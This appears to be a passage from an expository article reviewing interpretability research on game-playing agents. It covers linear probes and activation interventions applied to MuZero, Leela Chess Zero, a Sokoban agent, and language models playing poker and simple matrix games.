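A poor belief also didn't always lead to a poor action. In Leduc poker, Qwen's stated beliefs differed from the posterior by 0.22 on average, but 88 percent of its actions were within 0.01 units of the best available value, assuming that both players follow the equilibrium strategy for the rest of the hand.

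Since the action and the belief came from separate requests, the model may never have used the stated belief to choose its action. Only the request for a belief described the opponent, telling the model to assume one that nobody could exploit. A player who expects a reckless opponent might sensibly call, and then give the king a high probability when asked about an unexploitable one. Kingston and colleagues consider this the main alternative explanation for the low agreement, and say that they measured inconsistent behaviour, not the models' internal beliefs.

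Kingston and colleagues checked whether the models' actions fitted the correct belief, the equilibrium posterior, better than the stated one, as they should if a model knew the right probabilities but reported them badly. Overall, the difference was small. Qwen's actions agreed with the posterior 0.19 above chance and with its stated belief 0.18 above chance, and Mistral's figures were 0.10 and 0.07. This makes it less likely that the models knew the correct probabilities and misreported them, but they may have acted on some other belief that was neither correct nor stated. The researchers plan to look for such beliefs in the networks' internal activity.

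## Probes: reading what a network represents

AlphaStar and MuZero don't output reasons for their actions, and their internal states are lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers can still test what information these numbers contain and whether it affects the agent's actions. They have found networks that look several moves ahead without building a search tree, and networks that contain the information needed for a good action but choose a bad one.

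### Linear probes and interventions

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes while it processes an input. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers, such as whether a StarCraft II opponent has hidden a barracks near the agent's base. For each possible answer *k*, the probe calculates a score

$$\ell_k=w_k^{\top}x$$

where *x* is the list of activations and *w*ₖ is a list of weights that the probe has learned. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. The agent's own network stays the same throughout.

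An accurate probe may have computed the answer itself from information that the network merely passed along. Researchers therefore train similar probes on the raw input or on the activations of a network with random weights. If those probes are equally accurate, the first probe's accuracy is not evidence that the agent learned to represent the fact.

Even a probe that passes these controls shows only a correlation. Later layers of the network may not use the information, or the activations may track something that usually accompanies a hidden barracks, such as an opponent with few visible buildings. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations while keeping the input the same, and see whether the action changes. For example, they could add the weights for "hidden barracks" to *x*. If the agent then builds a bunker, and random changes of the same size don't have this effect, those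 activations influence its choice.

### MuZero's learned model

MuZero plans with three learned functions, which Schrittwieser and colleagues write like this:

$$s^0=h(o_1,\ldots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (\mathbf{p}^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$$

The function *h* turns the observations *o* into a first hidden state. Given a hidden state and an action *a*, *g* predicts the reward *r* and the next hidden state. The last function, *f*, estimates the value *v* of a hidden state and the probabilities **p** of the next actions.

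A tester can't check whether a hidden state is correct, but can check the predicted rewards. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the total reward that MuZero's model predicted for chosen sequences of actions with the total the real game gave for the same actions. The researchers trained 30 agents on cart-pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which a player lands a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout.

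The error was close to zero for short sequences of actions that MuZero would choose, but it grew with sequence length. The longest sequences had ten actions, or five in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the model is not fully value equivalent even for MuZero's own policy. This weakens Grimm and colleagues' suggestion that value equivalence helps explain MuZero's success.

MuZero's model was less accurate for policies that differed from its own. He and colleagues tried every sequence of eight actions in cart-pole and every sequence of four in the other games, and the model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In cart-pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

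These errors limit what MuZero can discover by planning. Its search normally favours actions its policy rates highly. When He and colleagues made the search treat all actions equally, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In cart-pole it had some success, but the same search did much better with the game's real rules. The policy therefore also keeps the search among actions whose results the model predicts well, so MuZero's usual scores are a poor measure of the model's errors on other actions.

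In the planning experiment, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's value estimates with random continuations in the model to isolate the model's contribution, so the results don't measure the full agent's strength. With its usual value estimates, MuZero played much better when it searched than when its policy alone chose actions.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

A network that runs without search may still work out future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this on Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They used about 22,500 puzzles that had a single winning move and that Leela solved but a weaker version did not.

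In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect that choice, even though the rook moves there later. Leela's network has separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares, so the researchers could test this directly.

They used *activation patching*, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from a different input. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

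They measured the effect in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct move. In the tenth layer, patching the destination of the player's second move, h4 in the example, lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

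The network also has components called attention heads, which pass information between squares. In one head, a single number controls the flow from the second move's destination to the first move's. Setting it to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had much less effect.

Finally, a probe predicted the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random weights. Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela's network looks ahead in some positions. The researchers chose difficult puzzles that the network solved, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven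 moves ahead and consider several lines of play. How it looked ahead varied greatly between positions.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Planning involves judging and changing a plan as well as looking ahead along one line. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of planning in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can easily make the level unsolvable, for example by pushing a box into a corner. The agent has no transition model and builds no search tree, but it has a memory and runs its network three times before each move.

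For every square, the researchers trained one probe to predict whether the agent would next step onto it and from which direction, and another to predict whether the agent would next push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. Similar probes on the raw board were far less accurate.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow from both ends, and some changed when the original wouldn't work. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if the agent was improving its plan.

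For the interventions, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the activations for squares at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control used random weights of similar size.

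| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe weights worked much better than random weights in most cases. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the control results varied between sets of random weights, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points.

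Like AlphaStar, the Sokoban agent builds no search tree, yet it forms plans that influence its moves. This result is relevant to the dispute about whether AlphaStar reasons about consequences.

### Correct moves that the network abandons

A network can also find the right move but not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues. They left out the contributions of all later layers and passed each layer's activations to the part of the network that chooses moves, to see which move that layer favoured. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the complete network chose another.

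About 87 percent of these "forgotten" puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network chose a quiet move instead. Yet in 97 percent of the puzzles, its value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose.

An early layer biased towards checks and captures could favour a sacrifice by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles, and patching that move's destination square again had a large effect. In 30 percent of the puzzles where patching indicated look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still favoured the correct move, setting the single attention number to zero made that layer favour a different move. Look-ahead evidently produced the solution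 in some puzzles, though luck may explain others.

The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the solutions. They estimated which change in activations makes the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations in the opposite direction. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, a much larger improvement than random changes produced.

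With this intervention, the network recovered abandoned solutions and also solved 34 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, but it failed 129 that it had solved before. The change probably made the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. The last layer is very useful in ordinary play. In a tournament between the layers, the complete network had a rating of 2,268, compared with 1,670 for the second-to-last layer.

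Training had not rewarded the wrong choices. Leela's policy is trained to imitate the results of its search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, 93 percent of its visits went to the correct move on average. Leela therefore usually plays the right move when given enough search, and most of these failures would not show in its results.

### From observations to beliefs to actions

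In a game with hidden information, an agent may play badly because it has a false belief or because it doesn't act on a correct one. Its actions alone don't show which, and asking it for its beliefs may not help. Kingston and colleagues' models, for example, often acted against the beliefs they stated. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used probes on three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) to examine separately how they form beliefs and how they act on them.

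The models played a larger version of Kuhn poker, a social deduction game called The Chameleon, and repeated games in which each player chooses A or B. The probes predicted hidden facts such as an opponent's card or strategy, and were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five facts tested. Sobotka and colleagues also trained the same kind of predictor on the information in the prompt. In the A-or-B games, these prompt-based predictors did nearly as well as the probes at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is roughly a matter of counting past choices. For harder facts, such as the game's equilibrium, their accuracy was close to chance.

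The models made poor use of this information. In about 95 percent of the A-or-B games, the best response to the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy would have earned more than the model's own play. This count includes games where the gain would have been tiny, because giving the worse action even a 1 percent chance slightly lowers the expected payoff. The share of the possible improvement over random choice that a model achieved is a better measure, and for Llama it was only 34 percent.

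Much of this failure may have little to do with beliefs. In the paper's sample game, A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points and B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. If the payoffs are independent random numbers, half of such games have an action that is always better. A model that misses it has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent. The models also favoured the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 90 percent when it was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response.

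The interventions give more direct evidence about whether the models use their beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues changed the activations to represent a different opponent, then compared the model's choices with those it made against such an opponent. In the A-or-B games, the change moved the model toward those choices in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50 percent. The weak effect could mean that the models hardly use their beliefs, or that the probe found only part of what they use.

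*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation when gpt-oss moved through a small grid to fetch a key and reach a goal. Probes identified the model's exact position in 35 percent of cases before it reasoned in writing and in 13 percent afterward, yet its actions fitted the decoded beliefs better afterward. In three examples, the model walked into a wall even though it had correctly answered, in a separate request, that the way was blocked. Replacing its written reasoning with text from another decision changed its action, while editing its activations had a limited effect.

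### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A probe usually tests one fact at a time, so it can't show that everything the network represents is consistent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks chose a legal next turn nearly 100 percent of the time, usually found the shortest route, and had activations that seemed to encode the taxi's location.

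Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks had learned a consistent map. On such a map, two routes to the same intersection should allow the same further turns, and routes to different intersections should eventually allow different ones. The networks did badly on these tests. The street map implied by their predictions contained streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist, and their navigation broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

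One of the paper's examples shows why legal moves are weak evidence. In a version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes an illegal move only when it picks a full column. With 1,000 rows, every column still has room in more than 99 percent of possible positions, so the program would look almost perfect. A tester has to compare longer sequences of moves to find the problem, because these eventually fill a column on one board but not on another.

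The researchers found similar problems in networks trained on the board game Othello. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* describes two compatible findings about such networks: probes can find a representation of the board that affects the network's moves, and the network's model of the game as a whole is fragmented.

### What a real-time strategy study would need

None of these studies examined a real-time strategy agent. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents learn to plan in games generally. To probe a real-time strategy agent, researchers would need access to its activations, which companies that offer their models only through an online service don't usually provide.

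Researchers would also need correct answers to train the probes. Jenner and colleagues could use puzzles with a known best line, and StarCraft II has nothing comparable. However, the game software tracks what the fog of war hides, so it could provide the opponent's real buildings and units. The agent's later actions could serve as labels for its plans, as they did in Sokoban.

The AlphaStar agent that found a hidden barracks and immediately built a bunker would be a useful first test case. Researchers could train one probe on the agent's activations and another on its raw observations, then check whether the first predicts the coming attack better. They could then remove that prediction from the activations while leaving the barracks in view. If the agent no longer built a bunker, it had probably relied on the prediction. If it still built one, it might have learned a simple habit of building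 a bunker when it sees a barracks, or the researchers might have removed the wrong activations.
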